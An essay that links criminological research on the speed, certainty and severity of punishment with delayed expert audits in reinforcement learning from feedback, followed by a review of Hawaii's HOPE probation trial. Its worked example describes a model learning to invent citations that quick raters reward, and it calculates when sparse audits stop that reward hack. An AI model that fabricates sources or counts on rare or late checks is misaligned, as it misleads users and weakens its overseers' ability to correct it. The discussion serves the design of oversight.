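# Swift punishment and late expert audits in reinforcement learning from feedback

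## Certainty, severity and speed of punishment, and how a model is trained on feedback

In criminology, celerity is the speed with which a punishment follows the act it punishes. Since the eighteenth century, writers on deterrence have treated it as one of three properties that decide whether a punishment works. The others are certainty, the probability that someone detects and punishes the act, and severity, the size of the punishment. Many politicians and court officials believe in swift punishment. Dušek and Traxler note in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (2024) that the United States adopted its Speedy Trial Act of 1974 partly to control crime.

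The same question comes up in the training of AI models. Developers adjust a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, by scoring its answers and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Quick scores are cheap, but some contain errors that training amplifies. Experts catch more errors, but they are slow and expensive, so they check only a sample, and the developers may have changed the model many times before a verdict comes back. A "punishment" here is a number subtracted from a score. Whether it has less effect when it arrives late is still a question about celerity, the speed of punishment, but most writing on celerity concerns people.

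### Deterrence from Beccaria to Becker

In *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), Cesare Beccaria gave two reasons for punishing quickly. The first was justice. Waiting torments the accused with uncertainty, and jail before the verdict is already a punishment, so it should be brief. The second was usefulness. Beccaria argued that a short interval makes people connect the crime firmly with the punishment, until they see the punishment as the crime's unavoidable effect. After a delay, onlookers see the punishment as a terrible sight rather than a consequence. Beccaria offered no measurements to support this theory of how minds link events.

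In the chapter on mild punishments, however, Beccaria emphasized certainty rather than speed. He ranked it above severity because a small penalty that nobody escapes impresses people more than a harsh one they hope to escape. He argued that a punishment is sufficient once the harm it causes, taking its certainty into account, exceeds the good that the offender expects from the crime, and that anything beyond that is "superfluous, and therefore tyrannical". He returned to speed in the book's closing sentence, which Harcourt quotes in *Beccaria's On Crimes and Punishments* (2013), writing that punishment must be "public, speedy, necessary", and as small as the circumstances allow.

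The English jurist Jeremy Bentham gave a numerical example of the threshold in *The Rationale of Punishment*. If a crime brings a profit of £10 and the chance of punishment is one in two, a £10 penalty weighs on the offender like a certain loss of £5, so the law must raise it to £20 to match the profit. Bentham's next rule was to raise the penalty again when it is far off in time, since distance weakens its impression on the mind and gives the offender more chances to escape. He did not say how much to raise it for a given delay, such as three months.

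Two centuries after Beccaria, the economist Gary Becker rebuilt the theory as a problem of choice. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. He wrote that expected utility as

p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, f the penalty in money terms, Y the gain from the offence, and U a function that turns money into satisfaction. For someone indifferent to risk, only the average amount of money counts, and the expression shrinks to Y − pf. If the lawful alternative is worth nothing, that person abstains when pf, probability times penalty, exceeds the gain. Bentham's £20 comes out of the same sum, 0.5 × 20 = 10.

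Someone who likes risk reacts more to a rise in the probability of punishment than to an equal percentage rise in its severity, while a cautious person reacts more to the rise in severity. Judges had long said that certainty deters more than severity, and Becker concluded that if they were right, offenders on balance like risk.

Becker's conclusion about the cost of detection is directly relevant to audits. If offenders respond only to the product pf, the state can save money by catching fewer of them and raising the penalty in proportion, without weakening deterrence. In the limit, the cheapest policy is to punish almost no offenders, but to punish those few extremely severely.

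Becker does not model the wait between the offence and the sentence. His function for the number of offences depends on p, f and a catch-all variable for everything else. He does account for time when he prices a prison term, which he treats as a discounted sum of lost earnings and lost freedom.

Later theorists mostly left speed out too. In *Deterrence*, Nagin attributes this partly to the difficulty of measuring speed and partly to confusion in the theory. A fine is cheaper the later it is due, but a person may rationally prefer to get an unpleasant punishment over with. Dušek and Traxler surveyed scholars who had published on crime in leading economics and criminology journals. Of these, 48 per cent thought swiftness played a major role in deterrence and another 24 per cent a minor one, but 35 per cent knew of no evidence on the matter and a further 22 per cent called the evidence scarce.

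### How feedback changes a model

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works by trial and reward, this way of assigning probabilities is called a policy. Training on feedback changes the probabilities.

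The standard method for training a model on feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its usual form to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. Developers first use examples (about 10,000 for InstructGPT) to teach a model to follow instructions. Next they ask people to compare answers to prompts (33,000 for InstructGPT) and use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how well people would like a new answer. Then the first model, now called the policy, answers a set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well.

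Comparisons are not yet scores. To get from one to the other, developers commonly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives as the usual way to model such data. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

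Equal scores give an even chance, and a gap of 1 gives about 73 per cent.

The reinforcement step repeats many times. The policy produces a batch of answers, and the algorithm compares each score with a baseline, often the average over several answers to the same prompt. The difference is the answer's advantage, A. The algorithm then moves the model's parameters in the direction

average of A(y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

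where π(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x under the policy, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises that probability fastest. Answers above the baseline become more likely and answers below it less likely. One such change to the parameters is an update. An answer can therefore have a perfectly good score and still lose ground, if its rivals score higher.

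Developers usually add a term that keeps the policy near its starting point, because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want. If the algorithm optimizes the proxy too hard, it finds bad answers that score well. A rater exploit is one such answer, which raters like but an expert would reject.

The formula for the update assumes that the answers come from the current policy. Such data is called on-policy, and data from any other policy, including an older version of the same model, is off-policy. Lambert explains that developers relax this assumption in practice, because most of the hardware sits idle if every processor waits for the slowest answer before each update, and a reasoning model may need 10,000 to 100,000 tokens or more for one answer. Developers therefore run generation and training at the same time and presume that nearly on-policy data is good enough, so even the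 quick scores are normally a little late and apply to a slightly older policy.

An expert audit, a careful check of a sampled answer by someone able to judge it correctly, can come much later than that, and it is expensive. According to Lambert's figures for 2026, one human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. Judging a million answers would therefore cost $10 million with humans at $10 each, and less than $10,000 with an AI model. If humans judged only 2 per cent of the answers, they would cost $200,000. These prices are for ordinary preference labels, and a doctor who looks up references presumably charges more.

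The cheap judgements also tend to be biased. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are biased but not very noisy. Noise tends to average out over many updates, but a policy trained against a biased score drifts towards whatever the bias favours. One published remedy is to send hard items to people and the rest to an AI judge. But a good exploit looks easy to judge and so would go to the AI, which is a reason to audit random items as well.

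### The invented citation

Suppose a model answers some medical questions honestly, including about thin evidence, and answers others by citing a study that does not exist. Raters, who have no time to look the study up, give the honest answer 0.6 and the one with the invented citation 1.0, so inventing a citation is an exploit that gains 0.4. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.4 means that raters prefer the invented citation in about 60 per cent of direct comparisons. Even sensible raters would produce this gap if they mildly preferred answers that look well sourced. In a batch with one answer of each kind, the baseline is 0.8, so the update makes the exploit more likely, with an advantage of 0.2, and the honest answer less likely, with an advantage of −0.2.

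Experts now audit 2 per cent of answers, which they pick at random. They always recognise an invented citation, and the developers then subtract a penalty F from that answer's score. Honest answers lose nothing. The exploit's expected score is

1.0 − 0.02 × F

which equals the honest answer's 0.6 when F = 0.4 / 0.02 = 20. Over 1,000 exploits the raters award 400 points too many, and the experts find 20 of the exploits and take back 20 points for each. With a smaller penalty the exploit pays on average. With F = 30 its expected score drops to 0.4, and honesty wins by 0.2.

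This is Becker's rule with a gain of 0.4 and a p of 0.02. Nagin points out that certainty depends on a series of probabilities, starting with arrest and then conviction given arrest. Here, p likewise depends on how often the experts recognise invented citations. If they recognised only half, p would fall to 0.01 and the break-even penalty would rise to 40.

Becker's simplest case, indifference to risk, fits the model better than it fits people, because RLHF maximises average reward. But GRPO, a popular algorithm, divides each answer's advantage by the spread of scores within a group of answers to the same prompt. If seven answers in a group of eight score the same and the eighth is penalised, the eighth's advantage is about −2.5 whether F is 20 or 200. A bigger penalty therefore cannot make up for rare audits in the way the formula implies. The worked example assumes plain averaging.

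The example also assumes that nobody warns the model. Tomlinson's *An Examination of Deterrence Theory* (2016) distinguishes general deterrence, the effect of a threat on everyone who hears of it, from specific deterrence, the effect of a punishment on the later behavior of the person punished. A threat works only if its target hears it and takes it seriously. Because the model gets no warning, the penalty changes its behavior only through the updates that use it, so specific deterrence is the closer comparison.

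The last number in the example is the audit lag. Training continues while an expert looks for the missing study, so the verdict enters training 50 updates after the policy produced the answer. The calculation that gave the break-even penalty of 20 did not include this delay.

### Three clocks

"Late" can mean several things here, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

Criminologists measure the delay before punishment in calendar time. In Dušek and Traxler's data from Czech speed cameras, the delay is the number of days between a speeding offence and when the ticket is sent, and it reached three months when the office fell behind. Calendar time by itself has no effect on a model. If developers stop training on Friday and resume on Monday with the experts' verdicts, the audit lag is zero even though a weekend has passed.

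Reinforcement learning also has a delay within each episode, which is one run of a task from start to finish. This delay is measured in steps. A chess program makes a move, for example, and the win comes forty moves later. Many algorithms multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, a number just below 1, for every step it lies ahead. With γ = 0.99, a reward 50 steps away keeps about 61 per cent of its value. The audit lag is measured in updates, not steps, so this discount doesn't weaken the expert's penalty, which is applied directly to the score of the answer that earned it. RLHF normally uses no discounting anyway, because developers treat the whole answer as one action with one score and set γ to 1. Lambert expects that discounting may become relevant again for models that act in many real steps, such as running code or browsing the web.

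The audit lag is counted in updates to the policy, so its length in calendar time depends on the pace of training. If an update takes ten minutes and training never pauses, 50 updates take a little over eight hours, and an expert who needs a week returns the verdict about 1,000 updates late. Some algorithms make several updates from one batch of answers (DAPO, a variant of GRPO for reasoning models, makes 16), so a lag of 50 updates can mean 50 batches or only about three. During the lag, the policy changes. The quick scores keep rewarding the exploit, the mix of answers shifts, and a reward model trained on older answers may go out of date.

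In people, these kinds of delay occur together. A driver who waits three months for a ticket also spends three months driving, and perhaps speeding, so a study that finds an effect of delay does not by itself show which kind caused it. Developers can separate them. They can hold the audit rate at 2 per cent and the penalty at 30, enough to make honesty the better-rewarded choice, and change only the lag, from no updates to 50, to see whether the model invents more citations. If it does, the delay may have weakened the penalty itself, given the raters more time to reward the exploit, or caused the penalty to fall on answers that the current model no longer gives.

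## Four ways in which delay could weaken a punishment

A driver speeds, gets the ticket three months later, and keeps speeding in the meantime. There are at least four possible explanations. The driver may have expected a ticket all along but cared little about a penalty so far off, which economists call discounting. The ticket may have come too late for the driver to connect it with the offence. The delay may also have suggested that enforcement was weak and that the next offence would probably go unpunished. Or the ticket may work perfectly once it arrives, and the only effect of the delay was lost time, three months in which the driver kept speeding.

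Discounting matters before the offence, when someone is deciding whether to commit it. The other three matter mainly afterwards, so they are relevant to specific deterrence.

### Discounting

Economists usually describe discounting with a factor δ, which works like the γ of reinforcement learning except that it applies once for every day of waiting. If the punishment comes t days after the offence, the threat weighs

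p · δ^t · F

on someone who is deciding today. This is exponential discounting, and with no delay it shrinks to Becker's pF, probability times penalty.

For someone who discounts by 1 per cent a day (δ = 0.99), a penalty 30 days away carries 0.99^30, or about 0.74, of its full weight, so a penalty of 20 feels like 14.8. If Bentham's £20 fine came a month late, it would have to be 20 / 0.74, or about £27, to have the same effect on this person. The break-even penalty of 20 in the citation example would rise just as much if this person were writing the answers.

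Bentham wanted the law to make penalties heavier when they come late, and courts may do this even without such a law. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Doing Time*, third parties support longer sentences and larger fines the longer a wrongdoer goes unpunished, even when the wrongdoer did not cause the delay. Slow courts may therefore also be harsher, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of delay by comparing them with fast ones.

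One per cent a day is a steep rate, though. In *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence*, Mastrobuoni and Rivers (2016) used a mass pardon in Italy to estimate how much real offenders discount future punishment. In 2006 the country released more than 20,000 prisoners, over a third of its prison population, on the condition that anyone convicted again would serve the pardoned time on top of the new sentence. Two people with the same original sentence could therefore face different terms for the same new crime, depending on when they had first gone to prison. Reoffending fell as the threatened term grew, but an extra year deterred less when the term was already long. Mastrobuoni and Rivers estimated an average discount factor of 0.74 a year from that pattern.

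So these former prisoners discounted the future as much over a year as the person in the example does over a month. At their rate, a 30-day delay would raise the break-even penalty only from 20 to about 20.5. The average covers a wide range, from 0.66 for immigrants to 0.99 for the well educated. It also comes from years added to a prison term, so applying it to a late fine is a guess. But if that guess is roughly right, discounting cannot explain much harm from a delay of a few weeks.

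The exponential formula takes off the same percentage for every day of waiting. A person might instead care a great deal whether something happens today or tomorrow, and hardly at all whether it happens in 365 days or 366. Hyperbolic discounting describes this kind of impatience. It replaces the power with a fraction:

p · F / (1 + k · t)

A larger k means a more impatient person. With k at 0.0117, a 30-day delay again cuts the penalty to 74 per cent of its size. But the first day of delay takes off 1.2 per cent, while an extra day after a year takes off only 0.2 per cent. An authority facing such people would gain a lot by eliminating a short delay but very little by shortening a delay from twelve months to eleven.

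In *Hyperbolic Time Discounting, Offender Time Preferences and Deterrence*, Loughran, Paternoster and Weiss looked for this pattern by giving 478 students a hypothetical choice about driving drunk. The answers fitted the hyperbolic form, but the evidence was weaker for punishments than for benefits, because delaying the costs had a smaller effect.

An earlier survey found no effect of speed. Nagin and Pogarsky (2001), in *Integrating Celerity, Impulsivity, and Extralegal Sanction Threats*, questioned 252 students at the University of Arizona about drinking and driving. The students' answers varied with the certainty of the punishment and, less reliably, with its severity. This is a problem for the discounting theory. Its formula multiplies F by δ^t, so a delay should act like a smaller penalty, and these students did respond to the size of the penalty. The effect of delay may have been too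 small to detect. At the Italian rate, a three-month delay shrinks a penalty by about 7 per cent, which a survey of 252 people could easily miss.

Nagin and Pogarsky (2004), in *Time and Punishment*, then separated discounting from poor impulse control. Someone who discounts thinks about the future but gives it little weight, while someone with poor impulse control fails to think about it. Among 6,504 adolescents in a national health survey, discounting was the better predictor of property crime, but only poor impulse control predicted violence. If a thief weighs the penalty against the gain, moving the penalty from next year to next week makes the theft less attractive. The change should make no difference to someone who throws a punch without thinking about any penalty.

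### Dread

Many people book a painful dental appointment for the first free slot, although anyone who discounts penalties should want to put them off. Jaynes and Wilson (2022), in *Dreading delayed punishment*, gave young adults scenarios with different kinds of punishment at different delays and found a strong, consistent preference for immediate punishment, though it was weaker for fines. They explain the preference by saying that waiting for a punishment is itself unpleasant.

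The economist George Loewenstein had put this idea into economic theory in 1987. He asked people the most they would pay to get or avoid various outcomes, some immediate and some delayed. Their answers for a kiss and an electric shock didn't fit the pattern that discounting predicts. People offered more for a kiss in three days than for one at once, apparently because they would enjoy looking forward to it. Dread has the opposite effect, making the wait for something bad unpleasant in itself. In *Neurobiological substrates of dread* (2006), some volunteers disliked waiting for a shock so much that they took a stronger one to get it over with.

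Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2013), in *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, measured how common it is to prefer sooner pain. They offered 35 people choices between different numbers of shocks to the hand at different times, up to about 15 minutes ahead, and then delivered what each person had chosen. The researchers left out two people who did not mind the shocks. The rest chose the later option only 29 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they were indifferent to timing. Eight of them always took the sooner shocks, however many there were. Of the other 25, 12 leaned towards sooner pain, seven ignored the timing, and only four preferred later pain, as discounting predicts. The last two preferred pain soon to pain a little later, but their preference reversed at longer delays.

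The models that best fitted these choices add a second term to the discounted penalty:

δ^t · F + D(t)

Here D(t) is the dread that builds up over a wait of t days. With discounting at 1 per cent a day, a 30-day delay takes 5.2 off a penalty of 20. If the dread from that wait exceeds 5.2, the late penalty is worse than the immediate one and ought to deter more. Fifteen minutes in a laboratory is much shorter than a year on bail, but Story and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked another 30 people about imaginary dental appointments up to eight months away.

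How much this weakens the case for speed depends partly on what the offender is waiting for. Fines seem to inspire less dread than other sanctions, so discounting is more likely to outweigh dread when the punishment is a fine. The effect also depends on foresight, since dread can deter a first offence only if the person expects to feel it. Choosing a sooner shock over a later one doesn't prove dread of the later one. In *Discounting of Future Rewards and Punishments in Rats*, the animals clearly preferred sooner shocks, but the researchers found no evidence of dread or discounting. The choices instead fitted the explanation that a shock spoils the rewards that come soon after it.

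Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence*, distinguish when people learn whether they will be punished from when the punishment happens. In the standard discounting model, only the date of the punishment matters, but if anticipation hurts, the date of the news matters too. An offender who does not know whether a letter is on its way can dread it even if it never comes, so a slow investigation may slightly hurt even people whom the authorities never catch.

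### Association

Beccaria argued that a short interval ties the punishment to the crime. An animal or a small child could learn from punishment this way, because such learning does not require anticipating future consequences. Early child psychologists took the idea seriously, and Dušek and Traxler cite work from 1924 and 1964 stressing that punishment should closely follow the misdeed.

Most of the direct evidence comes from rats. Cohen (1968), in *Punishment*, varied both the strength of a shock and its delay after a rewarded response, from 0 to 28 seconds, to see how the two interact. Liley, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *Sex Differences and Effects of Predictive Cues on Delayed Punishment Discounting*, gave 20 rats a choice between a lever that delivered one food pellet and a lever that delivered three pellets and a mild shock to the feet. When the shock was immediate, males chose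 the three pellets 18 per cent of the time and females 9 per cent. With a 16-second delay, the figures were 79 and 42 per cent. With the shock switched off, they were 83 and 45 per cent, so the 16-second delay had removed nearly all of the shock's effect.

The rats apparently knew the shock was coming and took the extra pellets anyway, which looks more like discounting than like a lost association between lever and shock. Liley and colleagues checked this by watching how much the animals moved, because rats go still when they expect pain. The rats moved less while waiting for a shock than they did after choosing the safe lever.

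The researchers then added a light that stayed on from the choice until the delayed shock, and the rats chose the punished lever less often. If the light worked only by restoring a link between choice and shock that faded with delay, it should have helped most at the longest delays, where the link was weakest. There was no clear sign of that, but the result is inconclusive because the same rats had also had more training by then.

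In *Delay of punishment highlights differential vulnerability to developing addiction-like behavior*, researchers made the shock stronger until each rat stopped working for food. Delaying the shock by three seconds made no significant difference, but with a 12-second delay, the rats accepted shocks of up to about eight times the charge they had accepted with no delay.

In one very small study, punishment seemed to work on children even after longer delays. *Effects of delayed time-out on problem behavior of preschool children* (2019) studied four preschoolers who hit others, broke things or ignored rules. Time-out, a short break from whatever the child was enjoying, still kept misbehaviour low in three of the four when it came 90 to 120 seconds late.

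The best reply to the association theory is that people can be told what a punishment is for. A Czech speeding ticket gives the day, time and place of the offence, so the driver can tell which trip it is for, however late it arrives. Buckenmaier and colleagues likewise conclude from the psychological literature that a delayed punishment needs some explanation in words to keep its effect. Criminologists have also objected that delays in these experiments last seconds, while courts take months. A defender of Beccaria could answer that knowing what a fine is for is different from wincing at the thought of speeding, and that only a prompt penalty makes people wince. That may be true, but it is a much narrower claim than saying that people cannot connect a late punishment with the crime.

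### What a slow response suggests

Offenders rarely know how likely they are to be caught, and the speed of a response may give them a clue. Dušek and Traxler use this idea to explain why Czech drivers who received late tickets were less likely to pay them on time. In their account, drivers took the delay as a sign that the office was unlikely to pursue an unpaid fine.

A made-up example shows how the inference could work. A driver thinks the speed-camera office is equally likely to be strong, catching 10 per cent of offences, or weak, catching 2 per cent, so the driver estimates the risk of being caught at 6 per cent. The driver also believes that a strong office sends 80 per cent of its tickets within a week and a weak one only 20 per cent. If a ticket arrives within a week, the driver can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, to conclude that the office is 95 per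 cent likely to be strong, which raises the estimated risk for the next offence to 9.6 per cent. If the ticket arrives later, the office is only 56 per cent likely to be strong, and the estimated risk is 6.4 per cent.

Even the late ticket raised the estimate slightly, because a weak office sends few tickets of any kind. The main difficulty with the signal theory is that an offender learns something about the enforcer from any penalty. Someone who had assumed that the cameras were switched off may learn nearly everything from the penalty itself, so the date on the letter adds little. Slowness can also suggest thoroughness, since a tax inspector who takes a year may have checked every receipt.

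If the theory is right, delay weakens a punishment by making it seem less certain, and an authority could offset some of this effect by publishing how many offenders it catches. The people most likely to offend may be the most affected. Wright, Caspi and colleagues (2004), in *Does the Perceived Risk of Punishment Deter Criminally Prone Individuals?*, used data on about 1,000 people in Dunedin, New Zealand, followed from birth to age 26. They found that beliefs about the risk and consequences of punishment made the most difference to the people most prone to crime, although theories of impatience imply that such people are hard to deter.

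### Lost time

Delay can weaken a punishment through lost time, because the offender carries on as before until the punishment arrives. This explanation assumes almost nothing about psychology. Suppose a driver speeds ten times a month, and a ticket cuts that to five for good. If the ticket comes three months late, the driver commits 15 extra offences, even though the late ticket reduces speeding as much as a prompt one would from then on. Dušek and Traxler call the gain from an earlier ticket mechanical.

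This kind of delay may not weaken the punishment at all. If a ticket's effect wears off after a year, a late ticket still slows the driver for a year, so the 15 extra offences at the beginning are offset by 15 fewer at the end. The delay leads to more offences overall if the effect of a ticket is permanent, as in the example, or if the driver was going to give up the car soon anyway. The extra offences may also stop before the penalty arrives. For example, a person arrested on the spot may reform that afternoon, even though the trial is a year away.

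The four mechanisms predict different things about what happens after a late penalty has finally arrived, and about what would make the delay harmless.

| Mechanism | Conduct after a late penalty arrives, compared with a swift one | What should make the delay harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Worse if the offender expects the next penalty to be late too | A larger penalty, or enough dread |
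| Association | Worse | An explanation of which act earned the penalty |
| Signal | Worse, perhaps also towards other rules of the same enforcer | Reliable knowledge of how often offenders are caught |
| Lost time | The same | No chance to repeat the act during the wait |

If a study found that offenders behave equally well after prompt and late penalties, that would count against the association and signal explanations, and against strong discounting by people who expect the next penalty to be late too. The lost-time explanation predicts this result. To detect lost time, a researcher would have to count offences from the date of the original act rather than from when the penalty arrives.

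### A penalty that is certain, explained and a year late

Suppose a shopkeeper makes £10 each time she breaks a trading rule. Exactly one year after each breach, she always receives a £20 fine and a letter identifying the breach. If she were fined immediately, she would lose £10 on each breach.

The letter connects the punishment to the breach, unless words can't restore the link Beccaria described. The shopkeeper can also infer little from the delay if she knows that the office catches every breach, though she might still conclude that it will be slow to pursue her if she doesn't pay.

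Discounting still applies, but whether it matters depends heavily on the rate. If the shopkeeper discounts like the average former prisoner in Italy, a £20 fine in a year feels like £14.80 now. That is more than the £10 she would gain, so the late fine still deters her. At 1 per cent a day it feels like 51 pence, and under the hyperbolic formula that gave the same answer after 30 days it feels like £3.79. Both amounts are below £10, so she breaks the rule either way, although they differ more than sevenfold. But if she worries about the letter while she waits, £20 in a year might deter her more than £20 today.

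How much time is lost depends on whether the shopkeeper knew about the fines. If she knew and took them seriously, she never broke the rule and the delay did no harm. But suppose she breaks the rule once a week and first learns of the fines when a letter arrives a year later. By then she has broken it 52 times, and 51 more letters are on their way. She may stop that same day, in which case the fine works as well as any fine could, but it comes too late to prevent those 52 breaches. The model in the citation example gets no warning either, so it is in much the same position as the shopkeeper who learns of the fines from the letter.

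## Hawaii's HOPE probation programme and its first trial

Probation lets a convicted person stay out of prison on certain conditions, such as keeping off drugs and meeting with a probation officer. In 2004, Judge Steven Alm saw felons on probation in Honolulu break these conditions repeatedly without consequence, until their officer asked him to send them to prison. Alm (2010) told a congressional subcommittee that officers waited for 20, 30 or more violations before filing a motion to revoke someone's probation. After the person was arrested, the case typically took another ten weeks to reach court, where the officer almost always recommended the full sentence of 5, 10 or 20 years.

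Alm's answer was HOPE (Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement), under which a violation leads to a few days in jail almost immediately. Criminologists call this kind of supervision swift-certain-fair, because every detected violation is supposed to bring a quick, small, predictable sanction. Hawken, Kulick and colleagues (2016), in *HOPE II*, counted about 28 American states with HOPE or a similar programme by January 2015. Much of the enthusiasm for HOPE goes back to one randomised trial in Honolulu.

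### Why the violations piled up

The officers waited because reporting every violation would have taken more time than they had. *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) reports that one revocation motion took about four hours to prepare and that an officer might see a dozen violations a week, so reporting them all would have taken about 50 hours a week. At the monthly meetings, more than half of the probationers tested positive for drugs and another 14 per cent didn't show up. Officers gave warnings instead, which probationers learned to ignore. The violations continued, so the officers had no more time than before.

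If this was somebody's tenth violation, Alm wanted to know what had happened after the first nine. The law gave him few options. His *HOPE Probation and the New Drug Court* describes revocation as an "all-or-nothing" penalty, and nobody wants to send a person to prison for years over one missed appointment.

Alm took the alternative from bringing up his son. He recalled that he would repeat the rules, name a specific consequence and impose it right away, and that the boy "learned to connect the bad behavior with the consequence". That explanation is Beccaria's association theory. Hawken and Kleiman rely more on impatience. They argue that crime attracts reckless and impulsive people, who care little about a distant and unlikely punishment. They also borrow James Q. Wilson's joke that no parent threatens a child with a 50-50 chance of being grounded nine months from now. HOPE set out to fix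 both the long delay and the low probability in that threat.

### From the warning to the cell

HOPE starts with a warning hearing. The judge tells a group of probationers in open court that everyone in the room wants them to succeed, and that from now on any violation will put them in jail. The public defender suggested this step. The rules were not new, but the court was about to enforce them for the first time, so it seemed fair to warn the probationers. Hawken and Kleiman think the hearing may be the most effective part of HOPE.

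Each probationer then gets a colour. Every weekday morning they call a hotline to hear that day's colour, and anyone who has it must take a drug test at the probation office before 2 p.m. For the first two months, a probationer's colour comes up about six times a month. People who keep testing clean move to colours that come up less often, eventually about once a month. Before HOPE, probationers often knew the date of a test as much as a month ahead, according to the National Institute of Justice's *"Swift and Certain" Sanctions in Probation Are Highly Effective* (2012).

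A probationer who fails the test goes straight into custody. The officer faxes the judge a two-page check-box form, asking the judge to modify the probation rather than revoke it, so a single violation is enough to justify the request. In the early years, about 70 per cent of the hearings took place within 72 hours of the detected violation, and hearings lasted seven minutes on average. Officers didn't have to attend because the defence rarely disputed such simple facts (Hawken, 2010, *The Message from Hawaii*).

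The usual sentence is a few days in jail, and time spent in custody counts towards it. People with jobs can often serve it at weekends. Probationers report to their officer on the day of release and resume probation. If someone misses a test or an appointment, the judge issues a warrant and the police go and find them. In the original version, further violations brought longer jail stays, and after three or four failed or missed tests the judge could order residential drug treatment.

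There was one notable exception to all this speed. A probationer who disputed a test result went free until a laboratory had checked it.

Alm held the first warning hearing on 1 October 2004 for 34 probationers, whose records were so bad that one more violation would have justified revoking their probation. Going by those records, the court could expect ten or eleven violations a week, but there were three in the first week and two in the second. The low number was fortunate because the court could punish every violation only if there were few.

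### The randomised trial

An early comparison produced impressive results, but the groups were too different for it to be conclusive. In the three months before the study, the HOPE group had failed 53 per cent of its drug tests and the comparison group 22 per cent. Hawken and Kleiman therefore ran a randomised trial in another Honolulu probation office, where officers had an average of 176 clients each. The officers identified the clients most likely to fail probation, and 493 of these qualified for the trial. In October 2007 a computer assigned 330 to HOPE and 163 to probation as usual. The two groups were similar in age, sex and criminal history, with an average of about 17 previous arrests per person.

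Twenty-two people in the HOPE group never came to their warning hearing. The researchers kept them in that group for the analysis, because dropping them would have removed some of the least cooperative people from one side only. After a year, the results were:

| Outcome after one year | HOPE | Probation as usual |
|---|---|---|
| Missed appointments | 9% | 23% |
| Positive drug tests | 13% | 46% |
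| People with a new arrest | 21% | 47% |
| People whose probation a judge revoked | 7% | 15% |
| Average days of incarceration in sentences | 138 | 267 |

All five differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01). The first two rows are averages of each person's rate, so someone who took 50 tests counts the same as someone who took ten.

The arrest figures are probably the most informative about crime, because the people running HOPE did not decide whom the police arrested for new offences. The drug results may understate the benefit, because the control group failed 46 per cent of its tests even though it knew when they were coming and could stop using drugs for a few days beforehand.

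The revocation figures are harder to interpret. HOPE let judges impose a short jail stay instead of revoking probation, so revocations could have fallen even if nobody had behaved any better. The incarceration figures are also for days sentenced, not days served, and early release would reduce the time served in both groups. Still, the HOPE group, which faced jail for every violation, was sentenced to about half as many days of incarceration as the other group.

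The National Institute of Justice, the research agency that helped design the trial, publicised these results widely. It now rates HOPE "No Effects" because of a later replication at four other sites.

### After 76 months

Hawken and colleagues checked the official records of the same people 76 months after the trial began. By then, 42 per cent of the HOPE group and 47 per cent of the control group had a new criminal charge. They call the control group "slightly more likely" to have one but give no significance test. In groups of this size, a gap this large would appear by chance about three times in ten.

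The HOPE group also had fewer charges per person, 0.91 against 1.12. Hawken and colleagues call this difference significant, but its p-value is 0.09, and researchers normally require less than 0.05. There is somewhat better evidence that fewer people in the HOPE group had more than one new charge (21 per cent, against 29 per cent of the control group, p = 0.03). Most of the difference in charges came from drug offences. The HOPE group averaged 0.12 new drug charges per person and the control group 0.27, while property charges were nearly equal at 0.34 and 0.36.

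The gap between the two groups was 26 percentage points after a year and five at the later follow-up, but these figures are not directly comparable because the first counts arrests and the second counts charges. The control group's figure was 47 per cent both times, over one year and then over more than six, which makes sense only if charges are much rarer than arrests. The later comparison was also less reliable because officers had by then moved 35 per cent of the control group into HOPE, and because the HOPE group had spent less time in prison and so had more time to commit crimes.

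The clearest lasting difference was in returns to prison, at 13 per cent for HOPE and 27 per cent for the control group. Among the controls, the rate was 15 per cent for those who later moved to HOPE and 32 per cent for those who didn't. This second gap is weaker evidence for HOPE than it looks. Officers moved people who were failing on ordinary probation, who might be expected to return to prison more often, but they could move only people whom a judge had not already sent there. That restriction would lower the rate among those who moved even if HOPE did nothing for them.

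### What else was different

A HOPE probationer's life differed from a control's in many ways, and only one of them was the speed of punishment.

| | Probation as usual | HOPE |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | No special hearing | A judge explains the rules and the penalty in open court |
| Drug tests | About once a month, on a known date | About six a month at first, on unpredictable weekdays |
| Response to a recorded violation | Usually no sanction | A sanction about 65 per cent of the time |
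| Typical sanction | Prison, after many violations | A few days in jail |
| Delay | Often months | Custody at once after a failed test |

Hawken and colleagues found that sanctions were much more certain under HOPE. For each of the first five violations on a person's record, HOPE probationers were about eight times as likely as controls to receive a sanction. The gap narrowed with further violations because the control group's risk of a sanction rose steeply after about a dozen. By the eleventh to fifteenth violation, HOPE probationers were only twice as likely to receive one.

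Referrals to drug treatment differed much less. Officers referred 62 per cent of the HOPE group and 58 per cent of the control group, but the HOPE group was more likely to attend.

### A threat that people overestimated

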